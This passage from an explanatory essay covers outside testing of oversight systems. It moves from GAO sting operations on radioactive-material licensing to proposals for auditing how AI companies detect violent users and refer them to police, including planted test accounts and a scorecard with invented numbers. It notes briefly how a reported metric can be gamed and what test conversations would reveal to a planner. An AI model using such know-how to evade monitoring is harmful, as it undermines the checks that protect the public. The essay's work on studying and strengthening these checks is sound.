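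In 2007 GAO investigators posing as West Virginia businessmen obtained a genuine licence with hardly any proof that their company existed, according to PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007). In 2015 GAO tried again with three fictitious businesses. Two attempts failed, but in the third an official accepted GAO's assurances "without scrutinizing key aspects of the fictitious business", according to the GAO report quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*.

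The last test began in 2020. NRC staff say that GAO set up five shell companies, with websites, in four states, partly to see whether the fixes made after the first two tests had worked. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators used shell companies and fraudulent licences to buy radioactive material from two American sellers. The investigators refused delivery, so the material went back. GAO concluded that the system for verifying licences did not adequately protect against forgeries, and recommended adding security features to the licences.

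Few of these attempts are enough to estimate how often the controls fail, but a single success proves that a gap exists. Repeating the exercise showed that the licensing offices had become harder to fool by 2015, although sellers could still be fooled with a forged document.

A test also changes little if the organisation that failed it disagrees about what counts as failure. GAO could only recommend a change, and more than two years after its 2022 report, the NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that its requirements already provided for the "safe and secure use of radioactive materials". The NRC judges the harm from a dirty bomb mainly by the deaths and injuries that radiation would cause directly.

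European officials have used mystery shopping to test how ordinary shops that sell explosives precursors treat a customer with no licence or no good reason to buy. EU law lets sellers complete some suspicious sales and report them afterwards, so the tester has to check whether the shop reported the purchase to the national contact point, as well as whether the sale went through.

### Testing AI companies

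The same method already works on chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's media charity Common Sense Media, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent received an alert.

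These alerts are not referrals to the police, but they depend on similar steps, since the company has to notice a conversation, judge it and tell somebody. The absence of alerts from thirteen accounts is worrying, because if the system sent alerts in a fifth of such cases, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. However, the accounts were new, and a real teenager's earlier messages might have made the danger clearer. The institute also found that some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

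Outsiders could extend the method to violence without involving the police. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A tester could check whether those messages arrive.

OpenAI has shown that it can publish useful figures about detection. In November 2026 it released software that looks for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as much abuse. Reviewers at one partner company confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags, and another partner found that it caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

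The 72% is precision, which doesn't account for the images the tool missed. The 90% describes what the tool caught and leaves out false alarms. The comparison with the old tool is more informative because it covers both missed images and false alarms. Violent plans are harder to score because a reviewer can usually tell whether an image shows abuse but not whether someone will carry out a threat.

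### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI's figures on violence are much less detailed. Rijo notes that when OpenAI announced its 200-odd referrals on 30 October 2026, it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to a particular person, or how many led to arrests. Its evidence that the referrals disrupt violent plots was two news stories about individual cases, one of them about the Brazilian farmer.

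Two cases are too few to support a claim about 200. OpenAI presumably chose them because they looked good, yet one is disputed. Readers would learn more from ten referrals picked at random, with any dull or mistaken ones left in.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and describe how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans, the number of chats it ends automatically, or how often its age estimates are wrong. Rijo observes that the promise of "meaningful findings" leaves the company to decide which findings are meaningful.

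A count of referrals could sit on the transparency page where OpenAI already publishes exact half-yearly counts of the police's requests for data.

### Will the new auditors check referrals?

The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 might provide the missing outside check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the cyber, biological and chemical risks they pose. An internal team should check that the controls, monitoring and detection work. An independent outside auditor should also assess them, and a committee of the board should receive all the reports.

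None of this mentions referrals, which are about what users might do. The accord mostly covers risks from the models themselves. An auditor could reasonably read "detection" to include spotting a user who wants help with a biological weapon, because the accord lists biological risks, but would need a much broader reading to include a man who threatens his manager.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit.

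The January standards are a good opportunity to add referrals, which would take one sentence asking the auditor to read samples of both the cases each company reported and those it dismissed. The auditor would need to bring in people who understand threats and privacy, because expertise in measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a teenager is dangerous.

### A scorecard for an invented provider

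The table shows what a useful six-monthly report might contain, using an invented provider and invented numbers. The provider's software ranks the accounts it flags for violence. Staff read the 60,000 ranked worst and 5,000 picked at random from the other 180,000.

| Measure | Result | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 240,000 accounts | Whether a change to the software made it stricter or looser | How many flagged users are dangerous |
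| Reviews | 65,000 accounts | How many users' conversations staff read | Whether staff read them carefully |
| Bans | 6,000 accounts | How often reviewers found a serious breach of the rules | Whether the user came back or went elsewhere |
| Referrals | 300 people | How often the company went to the police | Whether it chose the right people |
| Police replies | 48 real dangers, 96 reasonable concerns that proved harmless, 72 not worth sending, 24 too early to tell, 60 without a reply | A rough range for precision | What would have happened without the referral |
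| Cleared people | 168, of whom 4 spent time in custody | Some of the harm that mistakes did | How many other users became more guarded |
| Missed cases found later | 5 | Which step failed in each case | How many misses nobody has found |
| Time from flag to referral | Half within 9 hours; the slowest tenth took over 6 days | Whether cases wait in a queue | Whether the police acted in time |
| Planted test accounts | 28 of 40 dangerous ones caught; 3 of 20 harmless ones wrongly chosen for referral | Where the process breaks, and whether it improves | How well the company spots people unlike the test characters |

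The police reached a conclusion on 216 people, 48 of whom (22%) were dangerous. The provider's precision across all cases could be different, because police may be more likely to reply about cases that interested them. It was 16% if everyone in the undecided and unanswered cases was harmless, and 44% if they were all dangerous. The provider should publish this range and work on getting the last 60 replies.

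Staff read about 1,350 accounts for each real danger the police confirmed. Users deserve to see this number, since it roughly measures how much privacy is lost for each success. Some will think the loss acceptable and others outrageous, but no chatbot user can currently have an informed opinion about it.

### Looking for the cases the company missed

The 5,000 accounts picked at random are the most valuable part of the exercise. Suppose reviewers find three users among them who should have been referred to the police. At that rate, there would be about 108 such users among all 180,000 low-ranked accounts, over a third as many as the provider referred. The estimate is rough, because with only three cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 320, but even 20 would be worth knowing about. The review would take about 830 hours, and reviewers would read the conversations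 of nearly 5,000 people who had done nothing to warrant it.

Police data requests give a company another check on its programme, free of charge. When the police ask for data about a violent crime, the company can look up whether it had ever flagged that account and what the reviewer wrote. If it did this for every such request, it would soon learn whether its failures come from the software, the reviewers or the threshold for reporting to the police.

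Planted accounts test the same steps before anyone gets hurt. An outside team should create them and run them for weeks so that each has a history, and the reviewers should not know which accounts are tests. Some should belong to harmless characters who look alarming, such as a crime novelist, because otherwise a provider could pass by reporting everybody. In the invented results, the provider caught 70% of the 40 dangerous characters. With so few characters, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 82%, so a rise to 75% in the next report would be little evidence of improvement.

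One senior person outside the review team needs the list of test accounts, so that the company doesn't report an invented threat to the police as real. With the police's agreement, the company could also send each of its police contacts a marked practice referral once a year, at an inconvenient hour, and time the reply, a test that would have taught PST a lot.

Companies can also test their referral criteria on past cases. OpenAI's claim that its new criteria would have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case is easy to make now that everyone knows how it ended. A company could test such a claim by changing the identifying details of less famous cases, mixing them with ordinary ones, and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes.

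A company judged by a single figure can easily manipulate it. Suppose the provider sent the police only its 60 most obvious cases, and 36 of them were real. Its precision would rise to 60%, nearly three times the earlier figure, but it would miss 12 dangerous people whom it used to report. Publishing precision beside the results of the random sample would expose this, because the sample would turn up more cases that should have gone to the police.

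The provider should publish how many planted accounts it caught but keep the characters' conversations secret, since they would show a careful planner what gets noticed. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, makes the related argument that screening can deter people even when some DNA suppliers don't do it, as long as outsiders can't tell which ones. An auditor could see each AI provider's full results, and the public could see the catch rates.
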